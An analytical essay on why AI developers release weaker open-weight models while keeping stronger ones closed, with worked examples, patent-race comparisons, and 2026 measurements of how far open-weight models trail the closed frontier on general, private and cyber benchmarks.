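In a trailing release, a developer publishes a model weaker than its best one and keeps the best one closed. Alibaba publishes some models but keeps its Max models closed, and on 15 October 2026 Meta published Muse Spark Open, three days after it launched the stronger, closed Muse Wonder. A trailing release appeals to a company in second place because it helps everyone behind that company get closer to the leader, while the company keeps its own best work. But the company gives up more than it seems to, and most companies that have made trailing releases probably had other aims.

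### An example in months of progress

Suppose four developers have models at the levels below, where one level is the progress the frontier makes in a month. B publishes a model at level 8 and keeps its level-10 model closed. C and D drop their own models and start from B's.

| | A | B | C | D | A's lead over B | A's lead over third place | B's lead over third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
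| Before the release | 12 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| After the release | 12 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A and B each lose three months of their lead over third place, while A's lead over B stays the same. This happens whatever B publishes, because C advances and A and B don't. B loses a larger share of its lead, three of its five months compared with three of A's seven.

So B gains no ground on anyone. The release makes sense as an attack on A only if having C so close hurts A more than B. Say each month of lead over third place is worth $100 million a year to A, which makes its money by selling its model, and $20 million to B, which makes its money from advertising. The release then costs A $300 million and B $60 million. B still has to benefit enough from A's loss to make up for its own. It might if A can then afford less computing for its next training run, or if B was buying model access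 from A and can now bargain for a lower price.

All this assumes that C and D had no better free model to start from. If a level-7 model were already free, B's release would move them ahead by only one month.

### When the release is safe for the releaser

Call B's best level *b* and the level of the published model *r*. Followers who adopt it start *b* − *r* months behind B. If B improves by one level a month and C by *s* levels a month, B's lead after *t* months is

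(*b* − *r*) − (*s* − 1)*t*

If *s* is 1 or less, C is no faster than B, so B's lead never shrinks and any gap is enough. If *s* is greater than 1, C catches up with B after (*b* − *r*)/(*s* − 1) months. The table uses the levels from the example and assumes that A improves as fast as B.

| C's speed (levels per month) | Months until C catches B | Months until C catches A | Months until C catches B without the release |
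|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | Never | Never | Never |
| 1.25 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

A fast follower always passes B before it reaches A, so a company that tries to use followers against the leader is the first to be overtaken if they do well. If B wants to stay ahead of C for *H* months, it can't publish anything above level *b* − (*s* − 1)*H*. To stay ahead for six months of a follower that improves by 1.5 levels a month, B can publish at most level 7 instead of level 8, and A's lead over third place then falls only to five months.

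C can also gain a lot at once. If post-training on C's own data is worth two and a half levels, C reaches 10.5 and has a better product than B almost immediately. Something like this has happened in programming, where Cognition built SWE-2.1 on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and beat Moonshot's own update of the model on four of five tests. Moonshot had published its best model, so it wasn't holding back a stronger one. But a company with a two-month lead on a general index could easily have no lead in a specialist's field. It could copy the specialist's improvements if the specialist published them, but Cursor and Cognition mostly don't publish theirs.

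Overall, though, most followers are probably slower than the releaser. C at level 8 has the same product B had at level 8, but lacks the computers, data and staff that B used to reach level 10. The releaser can also keep its better base model closed. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares Muse Wonder Full with the earlier Muse Spark 1.3, both on the kinds of task Meta had targeted in post-training and on unfamiliar ones. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than the older model's results would have predicted. Meta attributes this to a larger, stronger base model, which helps post-training gains carry over to other tasks. The comparison covers only two models, both Meta's own. If the result holds more generally, a follower who post-trains a small published base can match the releaser on the tasks it trains for and still fall behind on everything else.

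### Publishing to spoil a rival's patent

Legal scholars and economists have studied a similar choice in patent races, where several firms work on the same invention and the winner gets the exclusive right to it. An invention can be patented only if it is new and not obvious given the prior art, roughly everything already public. *Publish or Perish* (Parchomovsky, 2000) argued that a firm can prevent a rival from getting a patent by publishing its own results. In the paper's example, one firm has designed a chip 10% faster than the best one available, which would normally qualify for a patent. A competitor's design is only 5% faster, too small an advance to patent. If the competitor publishes it, the faster chip is no longer a significant improvement on what is public, and neither firm can get a patent.

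The competitor needs only publishable results to do this, not a working chip. Parchomovsky expected firms to publish whenever they thought a rival would beat them to the patent, perhaps because the rival had started earlier or could raise money more cheaply. A firm that publishes can keep using its idea without a licence, and may later patent an improvement on it. A firm can also threaten to publish unless the leader grants it a cheap licence.

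Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, doubted that firms in second place could often spoil a leader's patent by publishing. American law at the time favoured the first firm to invent something over the first to apply, so a rival's later publication usually did the leader no harm unless the leader waited more than a year to file. A trailing firm's best opportunities came earlier in the race, when it still had some chance of winning, and the patent it spoiled might have been its own. The United States switched to a first-to-file rule in 2013, and Parchomovsky had noted that such a rule leaves more time for a spoiling publication. That weakens the legal objection, but publishing is still a bad idea for a firm that might win.

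Lichtman and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the leader may want to publish. Publishing makes the eventual patent less valuable and shows competitors how far ahead the leader is, so some may give up. But it also helps those who stay in the race and weakens the leader's own patent. *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2005) gives another reason for a firm that still wants the patent to publish. Each publication makes the patent harder to get, so the race lasts longer, which would suit a firm that needs time to catch up.

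### Why weights are different

Releasing a trailing model is somewhat like the chip example, in that a firm that can't win makes winning worth less, but here the leader's advantage doesn't depend on a patent. Publishing the 5% chip design does so much damage because it destroys the exclusive right to the whole 10% improvement. When B publishes a level-8 model, A can still sell its level-12 model and keep the weights secret, so it keeps its advantage above level 8.

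Publishing also helps rivals, which Lichtman and colleagues counted as a drawback, and published weights help them far more than a published design does. A chip company that reads about a faster design still has to develop and manufacture it, while C can download B's model and sell a product based on it within weeks. A would also have little reason to pay B not to publish, because Moonshot or DeepSeek could publish a similar model the following month.

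The argument about discouraging competitors fits AI better. C has little reason to pay to reach level 7 by itself if a level-8 model is free. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Mistral and the American start-up Reflection, which was launching its first model, both announced scores for new models in October 2026. Meta then published the weights of a better model before either company had released its own. Neither company gave up, however, and Amazon listed both of their models as open-weight in its December comparison.

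A later patent paper probably better explains why companies publish weights. *The Value of Giving Away Secrets* (Bar-Gill and Parchomovsky, 2003) describes an inventor who gives away part of the research so that others can build on it with less fear that the inventor will demand too much for a licence once they have done the work. More of them then build on it, and the inventor earns more in fees. Alibaba and Amazon do something close to this, with cloud revenue in place of licence fees. The strategy depends on the release being hard to take back, as it is under Apache 2.0 and much less so under a licence with many conditions.

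### How far behind the published models were

To reduce a leader's advantage this way, a company would have to release a model better than any that people could already download. None of the releases below did that on general measures of ability. The figures for the 2024 and 2025 models come mainly from their developers, and those for 2026 from Lambert, Raschka and Amazon.

| Published model | Date | Developer's best model | Distance between them | A better model that was already free |
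|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 (xAI) | March 2024 | Grok-1.5, announced 11 days later | 27 points on MATH | Qwen1.5-72B |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | March 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro | Up to 13 months | DeepSeek R1 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | GPT-5, launched 2 days later | 12.5 points on SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-235B |
| Grok 2.5 (xAI) | August 2025 | Grok 4 | About a year | DeepSeek R1 |
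| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | At least two months, and a smaller base | Kimi K3 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | Ergo itself, as far as is known | None | Kimi K3.1 Pro |

In most rows, the better free model is Chinese. Developers willing to use Qwen or Kimi gained nothing in general ability from these releases, though a smaller model may have been cheaper to run. The releases did much more for developers that can't or won't use Chinese models. Lambert estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

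### OpenAI's gpt-oss

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 31 January 2025 that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that open source wasn't its highest priority. DeepSeek had released R1 eleven days earlier, and Altman said in the same session that OpenAI would keep less of a lead than in previous years.

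OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models on 5 August and launched GPT-5, a closed model, two days later. It described the larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, as close to o4-mini, which it had released in April alongside the stronger o3. The open model was therefore more than three and a half months behind OpenAI's best even before GPT-5 came out. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, GPT-5 scored 74.9% and gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4%. The gap was smaller on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where GPT-5 scored 85.7% and gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1%.

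OpenAI was at or near the front at the time, so it resembles A in the example more than B. A leader that publishes a model shortens its own lead over the wider field, and it can't be trying to weaken a company ahead of it. OpenAI may well have wanted to win developers back from Qwen and DeepSeek. Altman said he wanted the world to build on open AI made in the United States, and two weeks earlier the White House had called for leading American open models in its AI plan. Altman was speaking at a product launch, but his statement also fits the timing of his January remark.

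OpenAI postponed the model's release that summer to run more safety tests. It also fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on biology and hacking to see how much harm an attacker could do with it. OpenAI found that the fine-tuned model stayed below its own "High" danger threshold and added little to what other open models already made possible. As in the example, this compares the model with the best free alternative, but in terms of misuse.

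### Google's Gemma and xAI's Grok

Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024, nine months after the leaked memo in which Luke Sernau recommended giving away small models. They came in two sizes, with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Google offered new cloud users $300 in credits to try them, and researchers could apply for up to $500,000. A year later, Google reported that the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 was comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a closed model it had first announced thirteen months earlier and updated since.

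Keeping Gemma small is a simple way for Google to protect its lead, because followers can train a 27-billion-parameter model further but can't make it match Gemini. The credits suggest that Google mainly wanted developers to adopt Gemma, and there is no good evidence that it meant to hurt OpenAI. Google might have liked to do so in early 2024, but a 7-billion-parameter model was no threat to GPT-4.

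xAI has been the most explicit about trailing releases as a policy. In February 2025 Elon Musk, who runs the company, said it would publish each version of Grok once the next one was fully out. In practice it took longer. xAI published Grok 2.5 in August 2025, by which time Grok 3 had been out for six months and Grok 4 for six weeks.

Grok-1 is the one case where hostility to a rival is easy to see. Musk sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024 for allegedly abandoning its open mission, and xAI published Grok-1's weights on 17 March. The release made it harder to call him a hypocrite, but it could do very little to reduce OpenAI's technical lead, since xAI announced Grok-1.5 eleven days later with a score of 50.6% on the MATH problems, compared with 23.9% for Grok-1. The licence for Grok 2.5 also forbade people to use that model to train others, so xAI was probably not trying to help OpenAI's weaker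 competitors.

### Meta's Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

In October 2026 Meta was in much the same position as B. Lambert places the two Muse Wonder models behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Muse Spark Open was somewhere above Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

The published model scored lower than Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had already released. Some observers thought the extra safety training had damaged it, but Lambert finds it much more likely that Meta started from the older Muse Spark 1.2, which lost only about a point on the Artificial Analysis index. Alexandr Wang had said in August that Meta was preparing to publish version 1.2, so the published model was probably at least two months old. When version 1.3 came out on 2 September, Meta would not say whether it would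 publish that version's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Kitson, citing Bloomberg, reports Wang's brief explanation for keeping Muse Wonder closed, which is that for security and performance reasons Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology. Wang also wants open-model development to stay centred in the United States, and would be pleased to see Chinese developers use Muse Spark Open. Meta's motives seem to be a mixture of safety, national policy and adoption. Lighter regulation is a less likely motive, because the European Union's exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models that pose systemic risks.

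The best evidence that Meta meant to weaken the leaders is Zuckerberg's argument that it is dangerous for a few companies to keep the most powerful models to themselves. But Meta kept its own most powerful model closed that same week, and the licence for the weaker one, Muse Spark Open, makes it harder for competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic to use. Companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue need a separate agreement with Meta. The conditions also cover derived models and the model's outputs, so Lambert thinks it is legally unclear whether developers can safely train other models on text it generates. He expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

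Whether or not Meta intended it, Muse Spark Open could take some business from Anthropic and OpenAI, even though stronger Chinese models were free. Lambert has repeatedly found that Western open-weight models get far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and quality.

### Amazon's Ergo

Ergo is a trailing release only relative to other companies' models. According to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*, Amazon's earlier Nova models were closed, and Ergo is the first model from a research team that Amazon set up eleven months before. Amazon has not announced a stronger closed model, and its comparison of thirteen models includes no Nova model. Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when Amazon published it, while Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64 days behind on its release day.

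Amazon has little reason to hold any model back, because it makes its money from the computing that models run on. Fried (2026) writes in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* that Amazon's advantage over firms that only make models is that it can give Ergo away and still earn money from running it. Amazon designs its chips and models together, so its own cloud should be a good place to run Ergo. It charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens there. In *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, Herrera (2026) quotes an analyst who said Ergo keeps Amazon "in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". Another analyst thought Amazon had decided to compete on cost and efficiency.

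Matt Wood, the cloud division's chief AI officer, told Fried that the market lacked a capable open-weight model from "a trusted, U.S. based organization". Amazon's figures support his claim. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a hard test of command-line work, the best closed models scored 65.2% and the best American open-weight model other than Ergo scored 12.9%. Ergo scored 46.2%, which reduced the gap on that test from 52 points to 19 for companies that will only use American weights. Companies willing to use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 63.3%, had already had a model within about two points of the best closed ones for a month.

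So Ergo reduces the leaders' advantage among American customers more than any other release in the table, but this is probably a side effect. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells Claude on its cloud, and it would lose some of that income if too many customers switched to Ergo.

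## How far open-weight models trail the closed frontier

The lags of 175 days for Ergo and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro come from a single index. Other measurements from 2026 put leading open-weight models two to ten months behind. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, and some from how analysts convert scores into dates.

### Calculating a lag

The usual method takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the days between the two releases:

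lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model with an equal or higher score

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, for example, on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.60 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, several closed models from 2025 fall just short of that score, including GPT-5 at 150.00 and GPT-5 Pro at 150.21. The first closed model to pass it appears to be Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45 and came out on 18 November 2025, giving a lag of 153 days, or five months.

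The result is less precise than it looks, because Epoch's confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28. At the lower end, K2.6 would only have matched GPT-5, released 256 days earlier. At the upper end, it would have been the best publicly available model for three days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

The real uncertainty is probably smaller. The leading models' intervals all reach about three points down and seven or eight points up, which suggests that much of the uncertainty is about the top of the scale itself and would shift K2.6 and its closed rivals together. But even a small error in one score can change the lag a lot. If K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, its lag would have grown by 103 days, because the closed frontier hardly moved between August and November 2025. If it had scored two points higher, the lag would have shrunk by only 23 days.

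### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI has published three general estimates of the lag. In November 2024 it put open models about a year behind. In October 2025 it put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, raised this to four months, or 8 points, for the period since January 2026. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the 90% interval for the 8-point figure is 7 to 11 points, so the small increase could easily be noise. The earlier drop from a year to three months is probably real, but part of it may come from a change of method, since the 2024 estimate predates the ECI.

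Points from different editions of the index aren't comparable either. In October 2025, Epoch said a 7-point gap was similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the May 2026 edition, those two models are 2.7 points apart.

The two figures from May, 8 points and four months, are also hard to reconcile. Epoch compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A simple count from Epoch's table also gives lags of more than four months for both Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6. Epoch presumably calculates its average differently, so its four months shouldn't be compared directly with lags for single models.

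The next table applies the simple count to Epoch's May 2026 scores. It also includes the lags Raschka calculated from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines a different set of tests.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | First closed model to match it on the ECI | ECI lag (days) | Raschka's lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33 | 71 |
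| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | o1-preview | 105 | |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | o1 | 34 | 130 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | o3 | 100 | |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | o3 | 229 | |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | GPT-5 | 173 | |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | | | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | | | 64 |
| Ergo | December 2026 | | | 175 |

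Neither column shows a steady decline. The ECI lag was short in January 2025, rose to more than seven months by that December, and then fell. Raschka's figures for the two latest Kimi models show a further fall, though on another index. Ergo's longer lag doesn't reverse this trend, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, a better model, was already available.

### Different answers about the same model

The lags on the two indexes differ by a factor of about two for Llama 3.1 405B and almost four for DeepSeek R1. Raschka's index evidently matched Llama with GPT-4o, since the 71-day lag is exactly the time between their releases. On the ECI, Llama scored 0.14 points higher than GPT-4o. Users couldn't notice a difference that small, but it means the lag is measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead and drops to 33 days.

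The estimates differ more for R1. Raschka's 130 days are counted from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. On the ECI, R1 scores about four points above o1-preview, so its lag is measured from the release of the full o1, 34 days before R1. The indexes differ on how good R1 was, probably because they include different tests.

Later revisions to an index can also change the estimated gap. In Epoch's October 2025 table, the first Kimi K2 scored 134.84, which put it 303 days behind. By May 2026 Epoch had rescored it at 140.60, which reduced the gap to 207 days by the same calculation.

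The measured lag also depends on which release dates are used. Epoch lists two dates for o3: 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and 16 April 2025, when customers could use it. Counting from the announcement would lengthen DeepSeek V3.2's lag from 229 to 346 days. Open-weight models can also have two dates. Moonshot, for example, sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before it published the weights. Raschka counts to the later date, which is the right one for a developer who wants to build on the model. The earlier date is the right one for comparing Moonshot's skill with Anthropic's.

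The lag also grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag rose from 64 days to 93 this way.

### Public and private tests

Most of these scores come from tests whose questions are public. A developer may train on the questions by accident, or build practice tasks that closely resemble them, and the scores will then overstate its model's ability.

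Researchers compared open and closed models in 2026 on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, they set score thresholds, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. From about 110 such gaps, they estimated that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. On both kinds, the gap had been smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and had grown since.

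Some of the extra four months may not be real. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies so that the model's developer never sees the questions, and a badly configured host can lower an open model's scores. Closed developers had also received some of the "private" questions. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and closed models had received the ARC-AGI puzzles through their APIs. Any advantage this gave closed models would exaggerate their lead. Still, the whole difference would disappear only if developers had done almost no tuning for public tests, which is hard to believe.

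The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found an even wider gap between estimates of how far a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, trailed. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks it was about level with closed models released two months before it, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI (2026)).

CAISI treats models like students sitting the same exam. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance of success is

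*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

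CAISI has an interest in the result, since its job includes advancing American leadership in AI. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the scores, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly. Its next assessment of a Chinese model was also more favorable. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a prompt from the developer, Zhipu, that raised the mathematics scores by 5 to 10%, and concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

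The scores in that assessment show how much the answer depends on the test:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics, public) | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions, public) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
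| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component, public) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The mathematics test is saturated. Every strong model scores close to the maximum, so the order, which puts GLM-5.2 ahead of Mythos Preview, is mostly luck. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as either closed model. PortBench is private, but that can't be the whole reason for the gap, which is just as wide on the public ExploitBench. Both tests are hard and require long stretches of independent work. Private benchmarks also tend to be newer and harder than public ones, so the difference between 4–6 and 8–10 months probably reflects difficulty as well as tuning.

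### Cyber capabilities

Government institutes have measured the lag most carefully for hacking, because defenders want to know how long they have before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

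AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The second was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. The two kinds gave different lags for GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June. The table adds CAISI's results and Zhipu's own claim:

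| Who measured GLM-5.2, and on what | Closed model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months at most |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, long network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

CAISI and AISI agreed closely on cyber tasks, which is reassuring because they used different tests. AISI considers its network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than GLM-5.2. AISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on the short tasks to those of Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, placed the DeepSeek model somewhere between Claude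 Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which was more than eight months old.

Other groups have found similar lags. 4o4 AI reports that GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind in a study that rated tasks by how long they take human professionals. In October 2026, Epoch put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The security company Irregular has a hard set of attack scenarios on which every publicly tested model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models started to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so that summer (Irregular, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*).

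These lags are all measured from the last closed model that an open one has matched, so they don't predict how long the next match will take. AISI stressed this because two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 had matched only earlier models. Kimi K3 was the first real test of whether an open model could match the newer ones. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, the best closed models gained full control of the target in about 20 of 41 cases and K3 in none. The institutes had run only a few tests on K3, but the ExploitBench gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

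A week earlier, the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) had given a different impression of K3. The model had just beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the building of the parts of a website or app that users see. So K3 did not trail in front-end coding, though it was at least several months behind in another kind of programming.

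### Cycles or a steady trend

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, argues that a single trend line is the wrong way to describe the gap. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: developers first mostly made models larger, then trained them to reason, and then trained them to work as agents. Each era began when a leading laboratory found a new way to make models more useful and moved ahead. Others then worked out what it had done, and the gap closed until the next discovery.

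Cloutier and colleagues chose a separate set of tests for each era, because a test from 2023 can't distinguish the models of 2026. On each test they set the era's best score to 100 and scaled the others to match, then averaged the results. At the start of the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 scored 39.9, a gap of nearly 36 points. When the reasoning era began, DeepSeek R1 was only 12 points behind o1-preview. They also measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era, and found that this time roughly halved from one era to the next.

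| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken | Average time between frontier releases | Frontier releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 update | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

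The first time in the table is measured from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API. The last column is the time taken divided by the average interval between frontier releases, and it shows no improvement. In each era, open developers catch up with a given model twice as fast as in the era before, but closed developers also replace their models about twice as fast. An open developer that matches the first model of an era is still two or three models behind, although the improvement from each model to the next may now be smaller.

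The halving also rests on three cases and some debatable choices. Cloutier and colleagues count Opus 4.5 as the first model of the agent era, though GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests. GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months, which is well over half of 8.5 months.

The ECI lags fit the idea of cycles only loosely. They do rise and fall, but they were short soon after the reasoning era began, and the rise to 229 days came mostly before Opus 4.5 began the next era. Some rising and falling would happen even without new training methods, because a lag grows daily and drops whenever a strong open model appears. A steady trend doesn't fit well either, because lags of 34 days and 229 days occurred within one year. The most useful part of the account is probably its warning that a small gap on today's tests is weak evidence of a small gap on the next important skill, since the tests that define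 that skill may not exist yet.

### Forecasts of the gap

Since 2023, people have predicted both that the gap would close and that it would grow. In a leaked Google memo, Luke Sernau predicted that small open models would overtake the large closed ones, which hasn't happened on general measures. Robin Li of Baidu said in 2024 that open models would fall further behind, but within a year DeepSeek R1 had brought them unusually close. In November 2024, Epoch predicted, based on Meta's Llama models, that the lag would shorten in 2025. It did, but Meta had little to do with it. Zuckerberg wanted Llama 4 to lead the field, but its Maverick version only matched DeepSeek V3 from the previous December on the ECI, putting it 205 days behind the closed frontier.

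Lambert expected the leading American laboratories to pull away because of their money and their users. The private tests offer some support for this up to spring 2026, but Raschka's figures for the two Kimi models since then suggest the opposite. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. That range was reasonable for DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests but too long for Kimi K3 on most public tests. None of these forecasters predicted how the gap would rise and fall over the past two years, so new forecasts deserve some caution.

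### Unreleased models

Every lag above compares models that people could use, but leading laboratories have often held finished models for months. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after finishing its training. They also estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and Anthropic's release of Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026.

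Open developers also need time between training and release, so only the difference between the two delays, not the full 114 days, should be added to an open model's lag. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how long it held Kimi K3 before release. Closed developers probably wait longer because they do more safety testing, so the true difference in skill is likely to be somewhat larger than the public lag. For customers and independent developers, though, the public lag is the relevant one, because they can't use unreleased models.

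### Ranges for particular abilities

On mostly public tests of general ability, the best open-weight models of 2026 trailed the closed frontier by two to six months at release, and the most recent were closer to two. On hard, unfamiliar work, they probably trailed by six to ten months in the first half of the year. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on mostly public tests, but nobody has published a comparable private measurement for it. If private tests still add about four months, as they did in the 17-benchmark comparison, its lag would be roughly six months. This is a guess, but it describes the model's all-round ability more realistically than two months does.

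The evidence on particular skills is best for hacking, where several groups using different tests mostly found a lag of four to seven months. In programming, the lag ranges from nothing on front-end work and some software tests to more than six months on PortBench. The only result for visual and spatial reasoning comes from a test in which models interpret 60 photos of IKEA furniture during assembly. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on it in September 2026, but the photos show only three pieces of furniture. In scientific work, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about half as high as Claude Fable 5.2 on the test in Amazon's comparison. Nobody has converted that gap into months, but it could well be the longest lag of all.

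These figures are for the largest open-weight models. Models that can run on a gaming graphics card are further behind. In August 2025 Epoch estimated that the best models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

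## What free weights do to the leaders' prices and revenue

An open-weight model can hurt a leading developer without matching its best model. If the open model is good enough for most customers and costs much less, the leader may earn less and have less to spend on its next training run. This can happen even if other companies only sell access to the published weights and never train them further.

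### From free weights to a smaller training budget

Once Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, any company with enough suitable chips can offer the model. Its answers are much the same whoever runs it, so hosts compete mainly on price and speed. A host that charges well above its costs loses customers to one that charges less, which should push the price towards the cost of computing. Closed developers selling something similar must cut their prices or lose sales, and either way they have less money for training.

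Any of these steps can fail:

- Hosts need permission to sell the model, which K3's larger hosts have to negotiate, and spare chips to run it on. When chips are scarce, hosts can also charge more than their running costs.
- Customers have to see the open model as a substitute for the closed one.
- The leader's losses have to exceed what it gains from cheaper computing and higher demand. A developer that halves both its price and its running costs makes half as much on each token, so it comes out ahead if customers buy more than twice as many.
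- The leader has to depend on revenue to pay for training. Investors can cover the shortfall for as long as they expect profits later.
- Its rivals have to lose less than it does. If A and B both cut their training budgets by a fifth, A's lead over B may not change at all.

The cost of computing also varies between sellers. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) explains that generating each token requires reading the whole model from memory, and that providers serve many customers with each read. A provider with more customers therefore spends less per token, so a large closed developer may be able to match a small host's price without losing money.

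### Prices at similar quality

The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026) compared 358 models on OpenRouter and found that closed models cost about 5.6 times as much as open-weight ones at the median. It also claims in its headline that the gap hasn't moved in three and a half years, but the data are too noisy to establish that. The 95% interval for the yearly change runs from a 23% narrowing to an 86% widening. The comparison also doesn't adjust for quality, and many of the open models are small.

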